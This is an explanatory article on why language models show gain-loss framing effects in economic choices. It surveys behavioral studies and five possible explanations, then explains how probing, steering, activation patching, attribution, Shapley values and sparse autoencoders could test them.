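# Why language models make the economic choices they make: internal mechanisms and the tests that could explain framing sensitivity

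## Framing effects in language models and five possible explanations

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by a change in wording, when the outcomes and their probabilities stay the same. Psychologists documented it in people decades ago, and in 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported it in GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Later models show it too. People now ask such models about treatments, investments and lawsuits, so both the size of the effect and its cause inside the model matter.

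Two prompts make a convenient standard case:

- Gain frame: Choose between receiving $50 for certain and a 50% chance of receiving $100.
- Loss frame: Here is $100. Choose between losing $50 for certain and a 50% chance of losing all of it.

In the gain frame, the sure option ends with $50, and the gamble ends with $100 or nothing at even odds. The loss frame has the same final outcomes, but the $50 from the sure option is what remains after losing $50 from $100. Someone who cared only about the final sum would make the same choice in both frames, whether that was the sure option or the gamble. A framing effect is a change in choice between the two frames.

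In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people tend to switch between a sure option and a gamble depending on how the outcomes are described. Their example, now usually called the Asian disease problem, is an outbreak that threatens 600 lives. People prefer the sure program when it is described as saving 200 of the 600, and prefer the gamble when the sure program is described as letting 400 die (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*).

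Kahneman and Tversky had already offered an explanation, prospect theory, in 1979. It holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, not as a final sum. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in simulated gambling, restates the theory's other two claims. A loss weighs more than an equal gain, and each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, which makes people cautious about gains and more willing to take risks to avoid losses.

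A rough calculation shows how this produces the switch. Suppose a gain of x dollars has the value √x, and a loss of x dollars has the value −λ√x, where λ (lambda) is the extra weight on losses. In the gain frame, the reference point is zero. The sure $50 is worth about 7.1 and the gamble is worth half of 10, or 5, so the sure option has the higher value. In the loss frame, the reference point is the $100 already in hand. The sure loss is worth about −7.1λ and the gamble −5λ, so the gamble has the higher value for any positive λ. The switch comes from the change in reference point and the curvature of the value function. Many studies of models estimate λ as the measure of loss aversion, but its size doesn't affect the choice in either frame here.

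Two wordings meant to describe the same outcomes can arguably describe different ones. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites work by David Mandel, who found that the effect in the disease problem largely disappears after allowing for how people read the numbers. For example, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. The dollar prompts avoid most of this problem because they account for all of the money.

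### Framing effects measured in models

Chandramouli and Gernand gave four variants of the disease problem to six models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Each vignette put 600 units at risk (people, equipment, hectares of forest, thousands of dollars) and offered a sure way to keep a third of them or a gamble on keeping everything. All six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (97% under gain wording, 70% under loss wording) to 79 in Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (84% and 5%). GPT-4.1 took the safe option every time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording. Paraphrasing a prompt while keeping its numbers and its gain or loss language changed the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, so any figure from a single vignette is rough.

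Framing has a milder effect on advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions from healthcare, finance, careers and consumer law. They worded the odds either as a gain, such as an 80% chance of success, or as a loss, such as a 20% chance of not succeeding. The models could recommend yes, no or uncertain. Their recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases but switched between yes and no in only 0.6%. The most common change, 1,301 of 2,153, was from uncertain under gain wording to no under loss wording. When the researchers first converted the probability to a standard form, changes fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. This is a useful remedy, but it reveals little about the cause because it removes the frame before the model decides.

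The story around the numbers can shrink the effect or reverse it. Payne wrote his own scenarios for five models, each with three options of equal expected value: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two. In a championship game, the models chose the 25% option in 85.6% of decisions in the loss frame and 0.8% in the gain frame. For a mid-career job change, the effect reversed, and the models chose the safe job 87.2% of the time when the story was about decline and 41.6% when it was about opportunity. For a company merger, the two figures were 65.6% and 62.4%, which is almost no effect.

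The sporting result is weaker evidence of a framing effect because the situation changes along with the wording. In Payne's loss frame the team trails by 15 points with two minutes left, which gives the coach good reason to gamble, while in the gain frame the game is tied. The career story has a milder version of the same flaw, since its loss frame adds layoffs and a shrinking industry. When Payne reduced the problem to symbols, the effect disappeared, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 called the options equal in 98% and 100% of runs. However, o3's published working assumes that value is proportional to the change in points, which makes the options arithmetically equal.

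Frames other than gain and loss can have equally large effects. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to vote in a survival game where everyone who picks A survives, but those who pick B die unless enough others also pick it. When the wording stated what would happen to the individual ("If you choose option A, you will survive"), the models chose B in 4.3% of trials. When it described the outcome of each majority instead, they chose B in 68.8%. The rules are the same, but the second wording leaves the reader to infer that A is always safe, so part of the gap may come from models failing to make that inference.

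### How a model arrives at a choice

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers, whose layers have two main parts. Attention lets the vector at one position draw on earlier positions, so the vector where the answer will go can include information from "$50" and "losing". A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, compare this network to an associative memory. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. This running total is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so information that an early layer computes stays available to later ones.

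At the final position the model converts the residual stream into a logit, a raw score, for every token that could come next. If the prompt asks for A or B, two of these scores matter, and the difference between them is the logit gap. Leaving all other tokens aside, the probability of answering A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where g is the logit of A minus the logit of B, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. The software then samples, which means that it draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a gap of zero gives even odds and a gap of 2 gives A 88% of the time.

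Researchers who can see the logits often prefer the logit gap to a count of choices, because counts barely change once a model picks the same option almost every time. A frame that moves the gap from −1 to 1 raises the probability of choosing A from 27% to 73%. Moving the gap from 4 to 6 raises it only from 98% to 99.8%, a change that a hundred trials would probably miss. Chandramouli and Gernand ran into this problem when they let their models read more about the options before choosing. Several models then took the safe option almost every time in both frames, but loss wording still had a detectable effect in nearly every condition on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to the logit gap.

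Developers build these models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Given the $50 prompt, a base model continues it as some document might, perhaps with an answer or another exam question. Post-training then turns the base model into a helpful assistant, using example dialogues and ratings of its replies. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is one way to find out which stage a tendency came from.

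### Five explanations

Nothing in this machinery requires the loss frame to favor the gamble. The difference arises somewhere between the word "losing" and the final logits, and there are at least five possible explanations for how.

The stored-value explanation applies prospect theory to the model's internal computation. The model computes something like a value for each option, the frame changes that value, and the model chooses the option with the higher one. Economists who fit preferences to model choices tend to favor this explanation. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), Ouyang, Yun and Zheng found across 30 models that a model's stated attitude to risk predicted how much of a $10 stake it would invest in a risky asset, even when they multiplied the stakes by 10 or 50. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), prospect-theory formulas gave the best fit for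 eight of nine models. The fitted loss-aversion coefficient, λ, was 0.88 to 1.59, compared with roughly 2 in people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a λ near 1 for versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 that reason before answering. As the square-root calculation shows, a λ of 1 does not rule out a change in choice between gain and loss frames.

A bigger worry is that a formula can fit choices without describing what produced them. Sun and colleagues instead tested a mechanism, borrowed from a theory that an indulgent context, such as a shopper treating herself, makes people weigh quality more and price less. Their twelve models did choose the premium product more than twice as often, on average, in indulgent contexts as in practical ones. But sensitivity to price and sensitivity to quality both moved as predicted in only 26% of the combinations of model and context. The models were not choosing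 at random, since doubling the price ratio cut premium choices by 15 points and doubling the quality ratio raised them by 44. They respond to price, quality and context, but context mostly does not change how they weigh price and quality in the way the theory requires. This is a problem for the stored-value explanation, at least in this form.

The recall explanation is that the model may recognize the disease problem, which appears in many papers and textbooks, and give the answer it has read. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg raised this objection in 2025 against experiments in which groups of models settle on shared conventions. Chandramouli and Gernand's data offer weak support for it. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read further details, they chose the safe option in at least 96.7% of runs in every scenario except the outbreak worded as 400 certain deaths, where the rates were 73%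 and 66%. The exception might be due to recall, since that scenario is the closest to the textbook problem, or to its explicit mention of deaths, but the researchers tested neither possibility. Payne argues against recall because a model that recited "gamble when losing" would do so in every story, and his models did not.

A sharper test changes the payoffs so that the published answer becomes the wrong one. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but people still tend to refuse offers below about a third. The study made rejection pay the responder 40 points, so that refusing any lower offer became profitable. Of twelve small open models, one set its threshold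 at 40. Another, Qwen3-32B, had no threshold in the standard game but acquired one at the human level in the modified game. It rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, even though rejecting those would have paid more. That looks like recall, but across the models, the ability to name the experiment when asked did not predict any of the behavior.

Language models will copy a published result when it is in the prompt. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) had GPT-4o read the abstract of a paper that reports strong loss aversion in people, and the model's own loss aversion (λ) was 1.79. It was 1.04 after an abstract reporting almost no loss aversion, and 1.09 with no abstract. Because the abstracts were in the prompt, with an instruction to use only that information, the experiment shows copying but does not test whether models reproduce results they remember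 from training.

According to the trained-norm explanation, post-training instills norms such as fairness or caution, and framing effects arise because whether a norm applies depends on the frame. Giving money to a stranger may trigger a fairness norm, while the same transfer presented as a currency trade may not. Ouyang and colleagues found evidence that training can instill caution. They took the base model Mistral 7B, whose responses were mostly risk-neutral, and trained it to be harmless, helpful and honest. Afterwards, 98% of its responses were risk-averse, and instructions to be risk-loving did not easily undo the change. But a general increase in caution does not explain a framing effect, which requires the norm to apply in only one of the frames.

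There is also evidence that much of the tendency comes from pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and tested the resulting models for 32 biases, including framing. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how cleanly a grouping separates, was 0.104 for grouping by base model and 0.028 for grouping by instruction data. Both scores are low, but the order was the same for two other base models. *CogBias* (2026) cites work in which instruction-trained models were sometimes more sensitive to gain and loss frames, so post-training may strengthen a tendency that began in pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues varied only the instruction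 data, so models could still learn norms from training on ratings.

The word-association explanation is that words, numbers or positions in the prompt push the model directly toward particular answers, without any weighing of the options. This could imitate the human pattern. In Chandramouli and Gernand's gain wording, "for certain" appears beside "saved" or "preserved", and in their loss wording it appears beside "lost" or "die". A model that merely avoided options pairing "for certain" with a negative word would switch just as people do. Models do respond to tone. Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, found that rewriting a text in a positive or negative light shifted the sentiment judgments of eleven models much as it shifted people's, with correlations of at least 0.52.

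The order in which options are listed can also affect a model's choices. Bin Tareaf tested models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any one round by betraying the other. Reversing the order of the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Presentation changes like this one altered behavior in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to what the models were told or how they ran altered it in 56 of 111.

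A base model learns from text by all sorts of people, so predicting the next word partly means inferring who is writing. According to the character explanation, the model uses the frame as evidence about what kind of person or agent is answering. Payne comes close to this explanation when he describes GPT-4o as adopting the posture a story implies, an aggressive competitor in one and a cautious professional in another. It would explain his career result, since someone frightened of layoffs would take the safe job. Stating a character outright has a strong effect, and a self-interested persona removed cooperation entirely in two of the models Bin Tareaf tested. It is less clear whether changing "receiving" to "losing" is enough to suggest a different person.

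The five accounts make different predictions:

| Explanation | When the frame changes | When the task is disguised | When an internal variable is altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | The worth of each option shifts, and the choice follows the difference | The effect survives if the amounts, odds and reference point stay clear | Raising one option's internal value makes the model choose it more, in any frame |
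| Recall | The choice matches the published result for that wording | The effect fades; if only the payoffs change, the old answer persists | Suppressing recognition of the experiment removes the effect |
| Trained norm | The norm applies in one frame and lapses in the other; the base model shows little effect | The effect survives only if the disguise keeps the cue for the norm | Weakening fairness or caution shifts choices wherever that norm applies |
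| Word association | The choice follows particular words, digits or positions, and varies between paraphrases | The effect disappears with the trigger words and stays if they stay | Altering the activations at the trigger words moves the answer, with no value in between |
| Character | The choice fits the person whom the wording suggests | The effect survives if the new story suggests the same person | Altering the inferred character moves risk-taking, generosity and tone together |

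More than one of these explanations can hold in the same model. Post-training might install caution by making a cautious character the default, and a stored value might be built out of word associations. Behavior alone rarely shows which ones apply. In Payne's English-language geopolitical scenarios, the models chose to escalate once in more than 700 decisions. They may have put a low value on escalation, learned in training to avoid violence, or answered as a responsible statesman would. New scenarios help only partly, because rewording a problem to disguise it may also change the implied speaker and the norms that apply. The last column of the table gives a more direct test, in which researchers read a model's activations, alter them and check whether the answer changes.

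## What probing, patching, steering and attribution can show

Suppose we give a model the $50 and $100 prompts and define g as the logit of the gamble minus the logit of the sure option. In this invented example, g is −1.0 in the gain frame, so at a temperature of 1 the model gambles 27% of the time. In the loss frame g is +0.6, and it gambles 65% of the time. The framing effect is the difference between the two values of g, 1.6 logits. In real experiments, researchers start from the same two measurements and then look for the part of the computation that accounts for the difference.

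Probes and mean differences read a model's activations without changing them, while steering and patching change them. Attribution patching estimates what a patch would do, and Shapley values are computed by editing the prompt.

### Reading the activations

A linear probe tests whether a simple formula can read a variable off the activations. The researcher runs the model on many prompts with known labels, such as 1 for a loss frame and 0 for a gain frame, and saves h, the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position. A fitting procedure then finds weights w and a constant b so that

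p(loss frame) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

comes as close as possible to the labels. For a quantity, such as the expected value of the gamble, the probe is an ordinary regression, ŷ = w·h + b. The test is how well it does on prompts that played no part in the fitting.

If a linear probe succeeds, the variable can be decoded at the layer and token position tested, but the model may not use it. For example, the model could encode whether a loss is realized or only on paper without that distinction affecting its choices. If the probe fails, the available data did not reveal a linear readout there, but the variable may still be encoded at another token or in a nonlinear form.

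Probes mislead most often when the label correlates with a simpler feature. Every loss prompt in the example contains the word "losing", so a probe that detects only that word scores perfectly without detecting anything like a reference point. Testing the probe on loss prompts that say "hand back $50" instead would show whether it relies on the word.

A probe's weights can also be misleading, even when the probe is accurate. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites a brain-imaging result that the weights of such a readout need not reflect only the signal of interest. Suppose one coordinate of h holds the frame plus some noise, and a second holds only that same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1), although the second coordinate contains nothing about the frame.

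A mean difference avoids this particular problem. It takes n matched pairs of prompts and averages the change in the activations:

v = (1/n) Σ [h(loss frame) − h(gain frame)]

In the two-coordinate case, the noise averages out and v points along (1, 0). Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, describe a popular version of this method. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, once followed by "(A)" and once by "(B)". The researchers randomize which letter stands for the behavior they are studying, so that the effect of the letter itself cancels. They built a direction for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 such pairs.

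Subtracting the mean activations for one frame from those for the other removes what the prompts share and keeps every consistent difference. For the dollar prompts, these differences include the word "losing", the opening "Here is $100", the loss prompt's greater length and any tendency to choose the gamble that the model has already formed. Some mean difference always exists, so it is informative only if it can distinguish the frames in new prompt pairs or change the model's choices. If it can't distinguish the frames in new pairs, the frame may have no consistent effect at that point in the model, or it may shift activations in opposite directions in medical and financial stories.

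### Steering

Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + a·v

Here a sets the strength of the push, and a negative a reverses its direction. For a small push, the logit gap g changes by roughly a(∇g·v), where the gradient ∇g is how fast g changes with each coordinate of h. The gradient depends on the prompt, so the same vector can have a large effect in one scenario and none in another.

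If adding the direction v to gain prompts makes the model gamble more, then v can influence the choice, but the framing effect may not normally depend on it. Adding a direction for anger might also make a model gamble more, although ordinary loss prompts don't evoke anger. To connect v to the framing effect, researchers need further evidence, such as the effect shrinking when they remove v from the loss run.

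A null result from steering is weak evidence, because the steering may have been applied at the wrong layer or too weakly, or the later layers may be insensitive to that direction. In the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether adding it will steer the model.

A large steering push can also damage abilities the test relies on. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering an exercise in "controlled damage". If the model can no longer read the amounts properly, it may default to one answer letter, and if that letter labels the gamble, the result looks like risk-seeking. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured side effects for 300 directions in each of four small open models, recording how consistently each direction changed the output across texts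 and how many unrelated features it disturbed. Simple statistics computed before steering partly predicted both measures. But the best predictors differed between models, and the directions picked as clean did better on both measures only in GPT-2 small.

### Patching the dollar prompts

Activation patching replaces a model's internal state with one recorded on another prompt, whereas steering adds to the existing state. The strength of a patch therefore comes from the model's own activity on that prompt.

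1. Run the loss prompt and save the vector at one layer and position.
2. Run the gain prompt up to the same layer and replace its vector with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and read g.

The two prompts differ in length, so most of their tokens don't line up. The simplest place to patch is the final position, just before the answer, where both prompts can end in the same words. Say that the patch there, at some middle layer, moves g from −1.0 to +0.2. The usual score is the recovery, the fraction of the framing effect that the patch reproduces:

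recovery = (g patched − g gain) / (g loss − g gain) = (0.2 + 1.0) / (0.6 + 1.0) = 1.2 / 1.6 = 75%

After the patch, the model gambles 55% of the time on a prompt that still says "receiving", so the state at that position is enough to produce most of the effect. The rest may come from the unpatched words, which later layers can still access through attention. The fractions recovered by different patches need not add up to 100%, and a patch elsewhere might recover 60% by itself.

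The 75% score does not show what the state represents, because the saved vector contains everything the model had gathered at that point. All five explanations predict that some such patch will work. The score would be the same whether the vector held a higher worth for the gamble relative to the sure option, recognition of a textbook problem, a signal that the usual caution doesn't apply, a trace of the word "losing" that favors the gamble's letter, or an impression of someone in financial trouble.

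Patching the final vector at the last layer always gives 100% recovery, because that vector determines the logits. High recovery late in the model may therefore only mean that the decision has already formed.

Narrower patches say more. If u is a candidate direction scaled to length 1, the researcher can transplant only the part of the difference that lies along it:

h′ = h(gain) + [(h(loss) − h(gain))·u] u

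If u came from a probe for the difference in value between options, trained on prompts with no gain or loss language, and this small patch still recovered 60%, that would be real evidence for the stored-value explanation. Another test is to take the saved state from a loss prompt whose gamble has a 90% chance of losing everything. If the state carries value, it should push the model away from the gamble, but if it carries only the loss framing, it should push much as before.

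If no single patch moves the answer, the model may hold the information in several places, so that replacing one copy leaves the others intact. Patching can also create combinations that ordinary text never produces, such as gain words with a loss state, and later layers may respond to these oddly. Running the patch in reverse is a partial check. The two directions agree if putting the gain state into the loss run lowers g from +0.6 to about −0.6. Researchers repeat such patches across many components to find a circuit, then measure its faithfulness, which is how much of the behavior the circuit reproduces alone.

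### Attribution to components and to words

A large model has far too many components to patch each one separately at every position. Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate all the patches together:

g patched − g gain ≈ (h(loss) − h(gain)) · ∇g

with the gradient taken in the gain run. One run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, give a score for every component. The estimate is exact when g changes in a straight line between the two states, and many components don't behave that way. Consider a unit that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. If its input is −1 in the gain run and 2 in the loss run, a real patch raises the output by 2. The gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimate is zero.

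A high attribution score makes a component a candidate for actual patching, but a low score doesn't rule it out. Selecting components by score can also mislead. A reader of the LessWrong post *do we need sparsity afterall* objected that sorting neurons by change times gradient would turn up a small influential set even if the neurons were random. Researchers need to compare the chosen set, on new prompts, with sets found the same way in a scrambled baseline.

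Shapley values assign credit to pieces of the prompt. The rule comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a total among the players who produced it together. The pieces enter one at a time, and each gets the average change in g that it causes over all n! orders of entry:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [g(pieces before i, plus i) − g(pieces before i)]

Turning the illustrative gain prompt into the loss prompt takes two edits, replacing "receiving" with "losing" and adding the opening "Here is $100". Suppose "losing" alone raises g by 0.4, the opening alone has no effect, and the two together raise g by the full 1.6. Averaging each edit's effect over the two possible orders attributes (0.4 + 1.6)/2 = 1.0 to "losing" and (0 + 1.2)/2 = 0.6 to the opening. But someone who loses $50 without first receiving $100 faces a different decision, so the average includes a prompt that isn't a frame of the original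 problem.

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi 2024, revised November 2026) applies the rule to models that choose between products. One question offers a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised the probability that Meta's Muse Glimmer would choose the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Adding five blank lines cut the same probability for Google's Gemma 4 12B from 0.915 to 0.593. When Mohammadi divided the credit for Muse Glimmer's answer among the 49 pieces of the prompt, the two prices and two travel times together received 11.2%. The largest single share went to the letter "B" in the instruction to answer A or B.

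The 11.2% should be compared with 8.2%, the share that four pieces out of 49 would hold if all the credits were equal in size. The scores also depend on the reference, here a prompt with underscores in place of words, which may make a model behave unusually. When Mohammadi changed the placeholder or the scale, the typical share for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B stayed between 16.4% and 24.6%, so the finding that the products receive a minority of the credit doesn't depend on those choices.

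A large Shapley value shows that a piece of text affects the answer on average across many versions of the prompt, but not how the model processes that text internally. A piece with a small value can still have a large effect. One sentence stating that the respondent is a consumer received only about 1% of the credit, yet adding it cut the chance that Gemma 4 12B would pick the cheaper flight from 91.5% to about 50%, by changing how the model responded to the other words. Mohammadi therefore reports two simpler numbers beside each value: the effect of adding the piece alone and the effect of removing it from the full prompt. For "losing" in the dollar example, these are 0.4 and 1.6.

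Mohammadi's most useful result for framing comes from exact comparisons of whole prompts. With the original wording, writing "costs only $200" made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight. Mohammadi then tested the cue in all 1,024 combinations of ten small edits, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option". The cue raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. If "only" worked by making the model represent the price as smaller, such edits should not reverse its effect. The pattern fits word association better, at least for this cue and model.

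### Sparse autoencoders and the dispute over them

The directions so far came from labels that a researcher chose. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a second network that re-describes each activation vector as a combination of a few features out of a large set:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder in the first line turns h into a long list of feature strengths, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder in the second line rebuilds the vector as ĥ. Training rewards a close match between h and ĥ and penalizes having many active features. A typical autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2-2B uses 73,728 features to describe a vector of 2,304 numbers. Each feature has a direction, one column of W_dec, that researchers can add to the activations as in steering.

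An economist might run a model on both frames, list the features that are stronger in the loss frame, read their labels, and then strengthen one to see whether the model gambles more. The initial comparison shows only that a feature correlates with the frame. Steering the feature adds causal evidence, with the limits already described. If no feature differs, the autoencoder may have failed to learn the relevant one.

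The usual weak point is a feature's label, which can be narrower than what the feature responds to. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a plain-language guide from September 2026, gives the example of a feature labeled "God" that might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. A feature labeled "financial loss" could likewise respond to lost keys and lost football matches.

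An autoencoder can misrepresent what a steering vector means. Mayne and colleagues decomposed their corrigibility vector and a vector of zeros, and got nearly the same features. The strongest feature had a value of 95.04 for the real vector and 89.06 for the zeros, because b_enc, a constant the encoder adds, overwhelmed the input. The autoencoder also can't give features negative strengths, which a steering vector needs when it is the difference between two prompts. Of the features active on their prompt pairs, 51.2% were stronger on the negative side, and the autoencoder gives these a strength of zero. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing each prompt separately and then subtracting the results.

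In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla took steering vectors for 950 concepts and looked for the matching concept among the top 20 autoencoder features. The match appeared at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance, so a vector that makes a model talk about a concept may not encode that concept. But the failures that Mayne and colleagues identified could account for some of the mismatch. The result is therefore about as much reason to distrust the names of features as the names of steering vectors.

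A broader criticism of sparse autoencoders is that they may not find a model's real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common directions. A concept as specific as "loss relative to money already in hand" could easily be among the rare directions that an autoencoder misses.

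Nobody knows the correct features for activations from real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with partly random ones. The random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on reading known concepts from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model. In one random version, training could still move each direction until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8, which leaves room for a learned component of 0.6. Even so, a good score on these tests is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

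Jørgensen and Hansen defend autoencoder features as a way to steer models. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, had found that simple methods beat these features at making a model write about a given concept. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that bad labels caused this result. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features then steered almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model's weights, but not as well as a plain instruction in the prompt. Anthropic continues to develop autoencoders and called them valuable in the June 2026 issue of its *Circuits Updates*.

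The two results are compatible because well-chosen features can do what their labels suggest even when most of the dictionary is arbitrary and the standard scores don't show it. But a feature that makes a model write about baseball would teach us little about loss aversion. A useful next test would apply Jørgensen and Hansen's labeling procedure to the partly random autoencoders and check whether those features steer as well.

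Some researchers now argue that the second network is unnecessary. Researchers used it because they believed that single neurons, the units inside the feed-forward networks, mix unrelated concepts. On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this belief in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. He estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the share of neurons interpreted in the older GPT-2 XL rose from 1.7% in 2023 to about 70% in a sample of 500. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features,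 and used neurons to trace circuits.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He also worries that knowing what each neuron responds to won't show what they do together. This may be true of the neurons behind economic choices. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi reproduces extracts that include a neuron tracking righteous satisfaction when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. If neurons are that specific, a general value for money would have to be spread across many of them, and reading them one by one might never show it.

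### Controls for a convincing experiment

*A Mechanistic Audit of LLM Policy Decision-Making under Concept Injection* (2026) shows that steering can flip a model's decisions even when the injected concept is irrelevant. The researchers gave a language model invented policy scenarios and added steering vectors at selected layers. Some vectors encoded ethical concepts relevant to policy, and others encoded irrelevant themes. The irrelevant vectors flipped decisions at least as often as the relevant ones. The framing of the policy affected the flip rate more than the kind of concept injected.

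Testing only the ethical vectors could have made the same flips look like evidence that ethical reasoning drives the decisions. The comparison with irrelevant vectors removes the basis for that inference, although it doesn't show that ethics plays no part. A flip rate ignores direction, so it would miss a difference that might exist, with ethical vectors moving decisions consistently toward one side and irrelevant ones scattering them. It also depends on how close the model was to indifference, since a push of 0.3 logits flips a decision with a logit gap of −0.2 but not one with a gap of −3. Measuring the signed change in the logit gap avoids both problems.

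An experiment on framing needs at least these controls:

- Held-out wordings. The direction should come from one set of scenarios and work on others, with different verbs, amounts and option orders. Mohammadi's 1,024 versions show how far a result from one wording can be from typical.
- Random and irrelevant directions of the same length as v. Purely random vectors are an easy test, because in thousands of dimensions they barely overlap with anything the model uses. Irrelevant concepts, extracted by the same recipe, are harder to beat. Random vectors drawn to match the spread of real activations, which Korznikov and colleagues used in some of their autoencoders, fall somewhere in between.
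- Both signs. If adding v makes the model gamble more, subtracting it should make the model gamble less. When both raise gambling, the intervention is probably just disrupting the computation.
- A placebo task. A direction that supposedly changes the weight on losses should not make the model prefer a certain $40 to a certain $50.
- A check on the answer format. Steering can leave the model with a 3% chance of answering either A or B and a 97% chance of producing something else. The logit gap still has a value in that case, and rescaling the two probabilities to sum to one makes it look normal, but the model has stopped answering the question.

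## Portfolio choices: reading a utility from the model's answer scores

In economics, an option's utility is a number for how much someone values it. The logit gap between two options is much like the difference in their utilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) treats the logits as utilities and uses them to estimate how risk-averse twelve models are.

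### Sampling as a choice between noisy utilities

Economists often assume that people pick the option with the highest utility, and that each utility has a random part that no observer can see. For option i,

Uᵢ = uᵢ + Tεᵢ

where uᵢ is the stable part, εᵢ is random noise and T sets the size of the noise. In a version that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail.

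With two options, A is chosen when ε_B − ε_A is less than g/T, where g = u_A − u_B. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, so the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)). Sampling from a language model follows the same formula, with the logits as the stable utilities.

The proof for a whole vocabulary takes a few more steps. Fix the noise εᵢ of one token. Any other token j stays below it with probability exp(−e^(−εᵢ − (uᵢ − uⱼ)/T)). Multiplying these probabilities together, averaging over εᵢ and substituting t = e^(−εᵢ) gives

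P(i) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σⱼ e^((uⱼ − uᵢ)/T)

This is the softmax, the formula that models use to turn logits into probabilities.

The identity lets economists apply their standard tools. They have to infer people's stable utilities from many choices, but they can read the logits of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, from a single run.

But the identity holds for anything that samples by softmax. A model asked for the capital of France also behaves as if it added Gumbel noise to a utility for each city, but this doesn't show that it values Paris. So the identity can't support the stored-value explanation by itself. Testing that explanation requires comparing logits across prompts, because a stored value for a portfolio should stay the same when irrelevant parts of the prompt change.

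Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, uses the same softmax form and avoids attributing any particular internal computation to the chooser. In Helzner's simulations, a realistic number of choices was enough to estimate how closely an agent follows expected utility. But the same choices barely narrowed down the agent's beliefs and utilities, because a change in one could offset a change in the other.

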